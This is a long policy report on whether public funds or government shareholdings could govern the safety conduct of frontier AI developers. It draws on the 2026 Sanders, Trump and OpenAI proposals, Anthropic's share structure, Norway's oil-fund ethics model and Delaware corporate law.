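# Using public ownership stakes to govern the safety conduct of frontier AI developers

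## What is being proposed, and what do governments already own?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. During 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump and the companies themselves all suggested that the public should own part of these firms, usually through a public fund, which is a pool of assets that a public body manages on citizens' behalf. Most of the suggestions aimed to give everyone a share of the money if AI makes its owners very rich while putting other people out of work. But an owner with enough votes can also choose who runs a company, and so might be able to decide how it trains, tests and releases its models. Whether a public fund could govern safety depends on what rights shares give their holder, and on how many of those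 rights anyone has asked for.

### Income and control

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on part of the company's profits and a vote at shareholder meetings. The profits arrive as dividends (cash payments) or as a higher price when the holder sells. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders do not normally give orders to staff, so one who wants the company to hold back a model has to persuade the board or replace it. A controlling stake is therefore enough voting power to decide who sits on the board, whether or not it exceeds half the shares. A passive stake is one held for income, with the votes absent, capped or unused.

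A company can separate a share's claim on profits from its vote, and Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, has done so to a large degree. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company's stock and Google 13.4 percent, but both hold a class of share with the usual claim on profits and no vote on general matters. The seven founders, through a company of their own, hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 percent of that vote, which elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes as a body of independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, elects the other four.

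Amazon is entitled to about a seventh of Anthropic's profits but has no say in who governs it. Likewise, a public fund that bought half of all the ordinary shares would have only about a quarter of the general vote, and the founders could still fill all three contested seats against its wishes. How much control a stake gives its owner depends largely on the company's charter.

### Owner, regulator, customer

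A government can influence a developer without owning shares in it. As a regulator, it makes rules that legally bind every company within their scope, whoever owns it. Sanders has also tried this route. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would regulate developers without giving the government a stake in them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that developers would need federal authorisation to build or distribute the most advanced models, and that decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

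A government that buys from a developer can write conditions into the contract and take its money elsewhere if the developer refuses them, but a developer that can do without the contract can ignore the conditions. If the government owns shares instead, it has whatever rights those shares carry, in that one company, and it gains and loses money as the company does.

A government's roles as regulator and shareholder can conflict. A regulator who delays a release for more testing costs the company sales, and if the government owns a tenth of the company, it loses money too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* raises a related worry, that a government with a stake would have a shareholder's reason to rescue a failing developer with taxpayers' money, much as governments rescued banks in 2008.

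### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page policy paper published on 6 April, proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay citizens directly out of AI-driven growth, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would invest in AI developers and other companies, and would distribute the returns to people whether or not they own any investments, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. This is a proposal for income, and OpenAI's commitment to it is light, as the paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

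The closest American precedent is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which has saved the state's surplus oil revenue since 1976 and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Fortune (2026) puts the fund at $91 billion and this year's payment at $1,200 per person. Nobody expects the fund to control how oil companies drill. Norway's much larger oil fund also exists chiefly to earn money, but it uses its shareholdings to press companies on ethical grounds.

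Anthropic has raised a similar idea with more conditions. Its list of possible policy responses to AI's economic effects, which it said did not necessarily represent its own position, included sovereign wealth funds that would give citizens stakes in AI revenues. It placed these funds among the ideas for the fastest-moving scenarios, those with dramatic job losses. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, includes "sovereign wealth models" and equity-sharing among the measures governments might need if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, a case in which the company says it is less certain of the right answers. For milder disruption, its priority is expanded unemployment insurance. Here too, the stakes are meant to provide income, and only under conditions that have not yet occurred.

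In early June, Bernie Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that developers had built their models from other people's books, songs, code and conversations, that this accumulated work is a public resource like oil, and that the public should therefore share in the wealth it produces. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. His Senate office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that the money could also go to housing and other public needs.

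Sanders wants the public to have control as well as income. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares to block decisions it judged harmful, and Sanders said when he introduced the bill that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". His article also presents the idea as one that leading AI companies have endorsed, quoting OpenAI and Anthropic, but this overstates their support. The companies had suggested a way for citizens to share in the returns, and neither passage he quotes mentions the public voting on what they build.

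The plan's annual dividend could also weaken the fund's control over the companies. A 5 percent dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and The Decoder noted in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were still burning large sums. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund could raise the money only by selling shares, and it would lose votes with each sale. Selling 5 percent of its holding every year would take the fund from half of each company to about 30 percent after a decade, however fast the share price rose. To keep its power over the companies, the fund would have to limit its payouts, at least until the companies make steady profits.

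Trump took up the subject in the same month. On 5 June he told reporters about a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", and said he had spoken to all of them, according to Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Ma also reports that the discussions then under way were about companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns going to purposes such as dividends for every household. Later in June Trump made the pitch more plainly, in words that became the headline of Hale (2026), *'It would make 'em rich'*.

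Trump spoke of income, but two critics doubted that the government's role would stop there. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that direct government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that he thought had already begun. The Decoder suggested that a stake could let the administration extend its influence over the industry without going through Congress, while giving OpenAI some political cover against future regulation. Both concerns are about informal control that comes from a close relationship rather than from shareholder rights, so terms that rule out votes and board seats would not remove it.

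The proposal with the most specific figure came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had first raised the idea of a government stake with Trump in early 2025. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a plan for each leading AI company to give 5 percent of its equity to a US sovereign fund, though he runs only one of those companies. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) and *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed the report. Four days later, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that OpenAI's main rival had not discussed a stake with the White House.

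A 5 percent holding would bring modest income and very little control. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation already controls OpenAI, and a 5 percent stake would not displace it. Investors at the time valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, so 5 percent of both comes to about $91 billion. That is the size of Alaska's fund, which is shared among fewer than a million people. At the 5 percent payout that Sanders assumes, $91 billion would give each American about $13 a year. Stakes in other developers and growth would raise that figure, but it is far below the $1,000 in the other plan.

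Gifts and share taxes have a practical advantage over buying shares because the US government runs a deficit. Economists on the left and right have warned that it would have to borrow to pay for a wealth fund, the British magazine Prospect reports.

### Anthropic's own fund

On 18 October, a month before its listing, Anthropic announced a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. The money might go to established charities or directly to particular groups of people, with workers displaced by AI as the leading example. None of the equity may pay for lobbying or political giving.

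Anthropic has set up its "public benefit fund" as a limited liability company that it wholly owns, so it is not a public fund. Citizens have no claim on it, no public body appoints its managers, and it gives the government neither dividends nor votes. The beneficiaries were undecided when the plan came out, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reported that Anthropic had yet to disclose either the baseline or the fund's governance. A private foundation in the United States must give away at least 5 percent of its endowment each year, whereas a limited liability company has no such duty and discloses less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". The fund is best understood as corporate philanthropy on an unusually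 large scale. Together with the founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their equity and a matching scheme for employees' donations, it would devote roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares to public purposes chosen by private people.

### What governments already hold

While these plans circulated, the US government was buying shares in other companies at an unprecedented pace. A Wall Street Journal tally, carried by Mint in late October 2026, lists 43 deals announced since the start of Trump's second term that involve stock or warrants (rights to acquire stock later). The Council on Foreign Relations puts the total spent at around $30 billion. At least 16 of the deals are with companies in metals, minerals and natural resources, and 14 are in semiconductors. The government has also announced stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, though most of those deals had not yet closed. Prospect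 lists the chip maker GlobalFoundries and US Steel among the holdings. The Journal's breakdown does not name any frontier AI developer.

The largest chip deal is with Intel, which sold the government a 9.9 percent stake in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion after the share price fell. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In US Steel, by contrast, it holds a golden share, a special share that gives it vetoes over named decisions but no income. Washington has made these deals one at a time, and Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations observed that there are "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer" for the portfolio. Analysts also say that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority. Trump floated a national sovereign wealth fund in February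 2025, which might have managed the stakes, but by July 2026, Fortune reported, his administration had made little progress on it.

By late 2026, three foreign governments had a financial interest in Anthropic, a leading American developer, while the US government had announced no such interest in any leading American developer. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm with state backing, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round of 2026, according to The National. The financial news site Caproasia also lists GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and the Qatar Investment Authority among the company's investors. These funds invested alongside asset managers and pension plans, and nothing about the purchases suggests that they wanted to direct Anthropic's research. Since Anthropic went public, they could hardly do so through ordinary shares, because the founders can outvote all the ordinary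 shareholders combined.

### The position in December 2026

The talks between OpenAI and the administration had produced no terms by June, and neither side had announced a stake by early December. When officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX on 3 December, they discussed the voluntary accord on safety controls that the companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, both by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House's account does not mention shares. The administration has no votes on the companies' boards that it could use if a company misses a date.

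Sanders's ownership bill has made no reported progress. He told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a "national emergency", and The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* describes the public-ownership plan only as legislation he has introduced. His September bill to ban superintelligence was still in committee in November. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce them.

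## What does Norway's exclusion model do, and could it become control?

For more than twenty years, Norway has judged the conduct of the companies it invests in. Its oil fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the state's petroleum revenue abroad. The fund is worth $2.3 trillion and pays for a quarter of the country's public spending, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund under a mandate from the Ministry of Finance.

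The fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies. Its mandate caps its holding at 10 percent of the voting shares in any one company, and its average stake in the world's listed companies is about 1.5 percent. So it cannot choose any company's board by itself, but it can vote with other shareholders, talk to managers, or sell its shares.

### How the model ran until November 2025

Norway began excluding companies to avoid complicity in their wrongdoing. *Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"* (Grova, 2026) recounts that the government appointed a commission led by the law professor Hans Petter Graver after revelations that the fund had invested in makers of landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Parliament adopted the resulting framework in 2004. The commission argued that someone who holds the door for a bank robber shares the blame, even if the robber could have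 got out unaided, and that someone who chooses to own shares for profit in a company likely to commit grave wrongs can likewise become complicit in them. The remedy is to sell before the next wrong happens. The commission left punishment for past acts outside the framework.

Tjøtta, an economist at the University of Bergen, calls the robbery comparison misleading in *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral* (2026), because the robbery has already happened while the company's wrongs are only expected. Even if the comparison holds, it sets a modest goal, because exclusion succeeds once the fund no longer owns the shares, whatever the company does next.

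The criteria covered products and conduct. The fund had to sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, tobacco and recreational cannabis, and Norges Bank could also exclude companies that depended heavily on thermal coal. Exclusion for conduct was optional. The Norwegian government's instructions to its 2025 review committee list the relevant conduct as gross or systematic human rights violations, serious abuses in war, certain arms sales, severe environmental damage, climate harm, corruption and other grave breaches of ethical norms.

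A conduct case started with the Council on Ethics, an independent advisory body. It searched databases, news and campaigners' reports for companies at risk, and sometimes hired consultants to inspect factories or plantations. It contacted the company, asked for evidence such as risk assessments and whistleblowing reports, and let it comment on a draft. In most cases the Council had to consider whether its information was reliable and whether the company was closely enough involved in the wrongdoing. If the case was serious enough, it recommended exclusion or a period of observation, normally four years. Norges Bank's board then decided. After the fund had sold its shares, the Council published its reasoning in full.

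The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* shows how selective exclusion was. The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases over those years. On its advice, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies and placed 23 under observation. The Bank chose engagement for another ten, an option the Council had no power to recommend, and observed seven companies that the Council had wanted to exclude. It therefore departed from the Council's advice in roughly one in seven of the cases where the Council recommended action. By the end of 2025, the Bank had also excluded 65 coal companies without a recommendation from the Council.

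Digital harms could fall within the criteria. The Council has considered companies that supplied surveillance technology and cases of serious violence resulting from online hate speech. But no criterion covers how carefully a company develops a technology that has not yet hurt anyone. In labour cases, the Council looked for serious, systematic abuses that were likely to continue. A frontier AI developer could rush its safety tests for years without leaving a record of such abuses, and the first visible harm might be the one the public most wanted to prevent.

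### Exit against voice

Economists call selling "exit" and the use of votes or dialogue "voice". Exit is weak because the fund's shares pass to another investor and no money leaves the company. The sale hurts the company only if it causes a lasting drop in the share price, so that the company has to sell a larger stake to raise new capital.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen examined the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). In a standard model of the kind they use, investors who are still willing to own the company must hold slightly more of it than before, and they demand a slightly higher return for the extra risk. The rise in the company's cost of capital is

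$$\Delta = \gamma \, d \, \sigma^2 (1-\rho^2)\, \frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $s$ is the share of all investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse to hold the company, $d$ is the company's share of the whole market, $\sigma$ is the volatility of its shares, $\rho$ is their correlation with the rest of the market, and $\gamma$ is the extra return that investors demand per unit of risk.

Suppose the company makes up 0.2 percent of the market, with volatility of 30 percent and a correlation of 0.7. Suppose also that investors demand a return 5 percentage points a year above the safe rate to hold the market, which has a volatility of 15 percent. This puts $\gamma$ at about 2.2. If an investor with 1.5 percent of all wealth, roughly the Norwegian fund's weight, boycotts the company, its cost of capital rises by about 0.0003 percentage points, or about $3,000 a year on each $1 billion of new shares.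 If half the world's investors, by wealth, joined the boycott, the cost would still be only about $200,000 a year per billion. The effect grows with the size of the target, but the smaller of these sums would hardly matter to a company with a valuable model to release. Berk and van Binsbergen calibrated their own model to market data and concluded that the effect was too small to change companies' investment decisions. They advised investors who want change to keep their shares and use their rights of control.

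Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling shares with voting them in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). Their argument for voting rests on how little a good decision costs a small shareholder. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $100 million and spare other people $500 million of harm. Someone who owns a hundred-thousandth of the company loses $1,000 if the measure passes, while everyone taken together gains a net $400 million. She will vote for it if she values a dollar to a stranger at even one four-hundred-thousandth of a dollar to herself. If most shareholders care about others even slightly, measures like this will pass. Selling doesn't work as well, because buyers who don't care about the harm buy the shares and undo part of the effect.

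The result depends on that majority. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales also found that if most investors are purely selfish, exit is more effective than voice, though neither generally produces the best outcome. A public fund that must maximise returns votes much like a selfish investor unless its mandate requires it to count the harm. The question also has to reach a vote, and shareholders seldom vote on whether to release a product. At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, founders hold special shares with extra votes, so a fund with a tenth of the ordinary shares could lose even if most other investors agreed with it.

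Norway's record offers limited evidence on whether exclusion changes companies' conduct. Norges Bank lifted 20 exclusions between 2015 and 2025 because the grounds for them no longer applied. Some of those companies may have changed in order to be readmitted, but they may equally have sold a business or stopped a practice for other reasons. The fund's share sales probably had more effect through publicity than through the share price. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* says that the Council's work has become a guide for hundreds of other investors, and a published finding of complicity can also embarrass a company in front of customers, staff and regulators.

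The option to sell can also support the fund's dialogue with companies. Grova, whose study the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions commissioned, argues that dialogue loses effectiveness and credibility if the investor cannot leave. That is plausible if the company fears the reasons the fund would give for selling. Some of the fund's rules suggest modest expectations of its votes. It may lend out shares for a fee, which normally passes the votes to the borrower. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global* requires it to keep at least one voting share in each company so that it can express a view. One share is enough to speak at a meeting but not to change the result of a vote.

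### From Caterpillar to the suspension

In August 2024 the Council told the finance ministry that it now interpreted unethical conduct more broadly in cases linked to the West Bank, which could lead to a few more exclusions. At the time, the ministry was not planning to rewrite the rules. In May 2025 it rejected an opposition proposal to let the fund buy large arms makers, saying that a thorough revision was premature and that ethical criteria should not change ad hoc, according to Forbes Croatia's *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine*.

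Within six months the government had reversed its position. In August 2025 the fund sold its holding in Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, because Israeli forces used its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. It also sold its holdings in five Israeli banks. GlobalCapital values the Caterpillar sale at $2.4 billion and quotes the US State Department as "very troubled". According to *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд*, Investor.bg's Bulgarian account of Bloomberg's reporting, prominent Republicans called for visa restrictions on the fund's managers and for tariffs on Norway beyond the existing 15 percent.

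The fund's much larger holdings in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft were also at stake. They came to $103 billion of its $1.9 trillion, and a UN special rapporteur had criticised the three companies in July for their business in Israel. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg told parliament on 23 October that the Council was reviewing several technology companies on human rights and war grounds, according to Dagsavisen's *Stoltenberg om oljefondet*. In Tjøtta's account, he feared that the reasons given for selling Caterpillar could be used to exclude every large technology company.

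On 4 November 2025 parliament voted to suspend ethical exclusions and review the framework. The minority Labour government won the vote with support from the right, against most of its usual allies. Interim rules followed three days later. The Council still looks for companies that breach the criteria, but sends its findings to Norges Bank as unpublished risk assessments. The Bank may vote its shares, talk to the company, or sell within its ordinary investment mandate, but may not exclude a company on ethical grounds. By October 2026 the Bank had sold no holdings in response to the Council's findings.

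The government gave several reasons. In the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), Stoltenberg said it had become harder to say what counts as contributing to serious wrongdoing, and the ministry cited complex supply chains and the blurred line between civilian and military technology. He told parliament that the fund had to be seen as a financial investor to keep its access to foreign markets. He also argued that selling the world's biggest companies would defeat the purpose of a broadly invested fund. Norges Bank later estimated that excluding Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would have cost the fund 533 billion kroner between 2012 and 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*. That is about $56 billion, or between 2 and 3 percent of the fund's present value. Technology shares did exceptionally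 well in that period, so the cost over the next decade could be quite different.

The government denies that it acted out of fear of the United States. Ingrid Fiskaa, a Socialist Left member of parliament, said that the lawmakers who backed the suspension were "without doubt" motivated by fear of how Trump would react. The timing partly supports her, since the ministry had refused in May to reopen the rules and the American protests came between that refusal and the vote. But the review of technology companies became a public issue in the same months, and it would have worried a finance minister even without a threat from Washington. The two explanations also overlap, because more than half of the fund's assets are in the United States, which makes American anger a financial risk as well as a diplomatic one.

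The Norwegian system survived excluding Walmart in 2006, but it stalled when the next candidates might have been companies on which a large part of the fund's returns depended. These companies matter to anyone designing a public fund to govern AI because they include Alphabet and Meta, which train frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the computing power behind others.

### The committee's answer

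The review committee, chaired by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one committee member teaches, sets out the main proposals. The committee proposes that when the Council identifies a serious risk, Norges Bank should as a rule try active ownership first and exclude the company if that fails. The Council would remain independent but would no longer recommend a response, which Norges Bank alone would choose. The committee wants the list of exclusions and the reasons for them to stay public, but the Council's reports would no longer be published automatically.

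The committee also proposed narrowing the ban on nuclear weapons makers to exempt companies based in recognised nuclear-weapon states allied with Norway, which would readmit several American, British and French arms companies. It warned that other countries could increasingly see sales made on ethical grounds as political statements and retaliate, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*.

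Economists who favour voice over exit might welcome the proposals' emphasis on engagement. However, the proposals give Norges Bank no additional votes, and they remove the public recommendation that put pressure on both the Bank and the company. ABC Color reports that Svein Richard Brandtzæg, who chairs the Council, says the old model helped to keep exclusions out of politics and that he will resign if the government adopts the changes. NewsInEnglish.no's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports that left-wing parties attacked the nuclear exception, while the Conservatives called the report a good starting point.

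Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would form a position after a public consultation, which runs until 15 January 2027. extraETF's *Tabu-Bruch beim Norwegischen Staatsfonds* (2026) predicts that the government's assessment will come in the spring and notes that the proposals would have a majority in parliament if Labour adopted them. A vote could follow mid-year.

### What would turn exclusion into control

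To gain control of a developer, the Norwegian fund would first need its 10 percent ownership cap lifted. Half of Anthropic at its 2026 valuation of $965 billion would cost about $480 billion, a fifth of everything the fund owns, and the founders could still outvote it through their special share. If the fund bought control of several developers, it would no longer be diversified. Sanders's bill avoids the cost by taking the shares as a tax, but his fund would start out holding only AI companies. Norway's government balked at the possible loss of three companies worth about 5 percent of its fund, and a fund invested entirely in AI would have a stronger reason to avoid any decision that lowered AI profits.

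Norway's fund would also need permission to buy shares in unlisted companies. It can buy into a company that has stated an intention to list, but the finance ministry refused to go further because it feared higher costs and less transparency, Verdict reported. A developer could therefore keep the fund out by staying private and not announcing plans to list.

A controlling owner would need rules of a kind the Norwegian guidelines never contained. The guidelines describe conduct so bad that Norway should have no part in it, whereas a controlling owner has to decide in advance what it wants the company to do, such as which tests must come before a release and who may stop the release. Tjøtta proposes that juries of twelve randomly chosen citizens should decide exclusions by secret ballot, with at least ten votes in favour and no reasons given. Such a jury could decide that a fund should sell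 its shares, but it couldn't direct a company the fund controlled, because the board would need to know what its owner wanted changed.

The fund would also need technical staff. In 2017 the Council hired an outside expert to help it decide which components made a company a nuclear weapons producer, even though nuclear weapons had existed for seventy years. Frontier models change within months, so occasional consultants would not be enough. The Council's experience with ordinary companies also suggests that documents are a poor guide to conduct. It found that companies did not always put good policies into practice, and it learned to ask for evidence of what staff had done.

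Finally, the state would have to accept responsibility for what the company does. By the Graver commission's reasoning, even a small shareholder can be complicit in a company's wrongdoing, and an owner that appoints the board is much more closely involved. A minority investor can end its involvement by selling, but a controlling owner that sells hands control of the models to the buyer. Norway has spent two decades persuading other governments that its fund is only a financial investor, and the sale of one small American holding was enough to put that in doubt.

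## What could a controlling owner order a developer to do?

A controlling owner would have to act through the board, and the board through the chief executive. The chief executive decides whether to start a training run or release a model, or delegates that decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, so Delaware corporate law sets most of the rules at each step.

### From the vote to the model

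Under Delaware's statute, a company's board directs its business unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in 1906, when it held that directors who thought a sale of their company's assets unwise could refuse to carry it out, even though a majority of shareholders had voted for it. The usual justification is that directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the company and all its shareholders. A majority owner who could give orders directly would be managing other people's money without the duties that bind a board.

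If the directors refuse an owner's order, the owner can replace them at the annual meeting or, more quickly, remove them. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a Delaware director at any time without giving a reason. They can do this by signing a document instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it, as many listed companies' charters do. Some companies stagger their boards, so that only a third of the seats come up each year, and shareholders can then usually remove a director only for serious misconduct. A new majority owner needs two annual meetings to win control of such a board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes Anthropic's plan to stagger its board once most of its founders have left and their special share has lapsed.

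An owner who controls the board also controls the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, but it can elect and remove the directors who could. A board majority can also pass very specific resolutions. It could require its own approval for any training run above a certain size, forbid a release until outside testers have reported, or limit a new model to named customers. It could immediately dismiss an executive who ignored such a resolution. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee of two directors, which a new majority could enlarge and give the final decision on releases.

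The board cannot release the company from its contracts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay those bills through a year without training. A pause of several years, while rivals kept releasing better models, would probably ruin it.

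Shareholders can also change the company's rules. The most important ones are in the charter, and in Delaware the board normally has to propose an amendment before the holders of a majority of all the shares approve it. Charters often require a larger majority. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch examined the charter Anthropic had before its listing, which contained thresholds of 75 and 85 percent. An owner with half the votes can block a change that needs 85 percent, but cannot make one alone.

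Bylaws, which cover the day-to-day running of the company, are easier to change because shareholders can usually amend them without the board's approval. But Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2008, in a case about the software company CA, that a bylaw may not force directors to make decisions that their duties could forbid. A bylaw requiring the board to read an independent test report before voting on a release would probably survive a challenge, but one banning the release probably would not.

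An owner can also demand to see company records, but since 2025 Delaware has limited most such demands to formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers given to directors. A worrying test result that nobody took to the board would normally be excluded. Directors can see any record reasonably related to their job, so a board seat is useful even to an owner without a majority.

Finally, an owner can bargain for a contract that requires its consent to certain decisions. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's approval for 18 kinds of decision, because it gave him too much of the board's authority. Within months the legislature changed the law to let a Delaware company promise a shareholder that it will not do certain things without that shareholder's consent. The board can sign such an agreement without asking the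 other shareholders. So the US government could ask a developer for the right to approve each major release even if it held only a few shares.

### The golden share

A golden share puts the same kind of veto in the charter, which lists the decisions that need the holder's consent. Delaware law permits this because it makes the board's power to manage the company subject to the charter. The veto holds regardless of how other shareholders vote, and it binds future directors and anyone who buys the company. If the charter also protects the share, the company cannot abolish it without the holder's consent.

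The hard part is defining which decisions the holder can veto. A veto over "unsafe releases" could lead to a lawsuit over the meaning of "unsafe" each time the holder used it. A veto over the first release of any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing is easier to apply, but it would miss an update that gave an old model a dangerous new ability. The charter would also have to specify how long the holder may take to answer, and whether silence counts as consent.

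A veto also applies only to what the company proposes. The holder of a golden share could block a release, or refuse consent until the company had done another month of testing, but could not replace a chief executive who kept making bad proposals.

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, traces the Sanders plan to two other law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed that large AI companies pay a tax in stock, in proportion to their existing share classes. Avi-Yonah thinks the main reason to take the stock is the regulatory control it could bring, but he prefers a golden share because ordinary shares bring too little control. The government would also lose some of that control each time it sold ordinary shares to raise money, whereas a golden share could let it keep its vetoes after selling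 everything else.

### What a controlling owner owes the other shareholders

A controlling shareholder owes duties to the minority shareholders. Delaware treats shareholders as controlling if they hold a majority of the votes or can choose most of the board. Since 2025, its statute has also covered shareholders who have at least a third of the votes and managerial power equivalent to a majority owner's. When a controlling shareholder has an interest in a deal with the company, a court can review whether the process and price were fair, unless independent directors or the other shareholders have properly approved the deal. As a buyer of AI services, the US government would fall under this rule if it controlled Anthropic and made it sell Claude to the Pentagon at a discount.

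The rule applies less clearly to a safety decision. Suppose the government owns half of a developer and its directors hold back a model for six months, which costs the company $5 billion. The government has taken no money from anyone, but it has obtained the public safety it wanted, while the other shareholders have borne half the cost and received the same safety as everyone else. It isn't clear whether a Delaware court would treat that as self-dealing by a controller.

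The closest precedent is a 2024 case about Edward Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown. He removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop a plan to liquidate part of the company. The judge held that a controller can breach a duty to minority shareholders by how it votes, but found Lampert's votes justified because he reasonably believed the liquidation would destroy value. A public fund that used its votes to hold back a profitable model would find them harder to justify, because it would be accepting a loss of value for the sake of people outside the company.

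Directors of a public benefit corporation have more legal room to put safety ahead of profit, because they must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing, gives that benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law protects the directors' balancing decision if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Anthropic's directors could therefore delay a model on safety grounds with little legal risk. Directors of an ordinary company such as Alphabet would have to justify the delay as good for the company in the long run. They often could, because a disaster would bring lawsuits and lost customers.

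Avi-Yonah notes that people harmed by a model generally cannot sue the company's shareholders. He expects the government's risk to be political, with voters blaming it for failing to stop the harm.

### The terms of the Sanders bill

Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would replace much of this ordinary law for developers above a size threshold. Each would have to issue the Treasury enough new stock to give it 50 percent of the equity, spread across the share classes in their existing proportions, whatever its charter said about limits or approvals. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund. Every existing holder's percentage stake would halve, so an Anthropic share bought at the offering price of $83 would, other things being equal, be worth $41.50.

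The public's half would also be fairly durable. Whenever the company issued more shares, including to its staff, it would owe the fund an equal number. Under the bill, payouts to the public also could not require the fund to sell stock, which guards against losing votes through yearly sales.

The Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the votes. The President would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. An accompanying summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the names as bipartisan, but the bill's text gives the minority parties no list of their own. It protects them by allowing no more than four commissioners from one party. One seat must go to someone with experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, and another to a representative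 of public safety or national security.

The commission would have to put as many directors on each board as its shares allowed. Both the commission and those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill treats this as consistent with the directors' fiduciary duties even when it costs shareholders money. Nobody could successfully sue the directors, or a board that acted with them, for putting those goals first. This protection would settle the question that Delaware law leaves open, and it would also override a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests.

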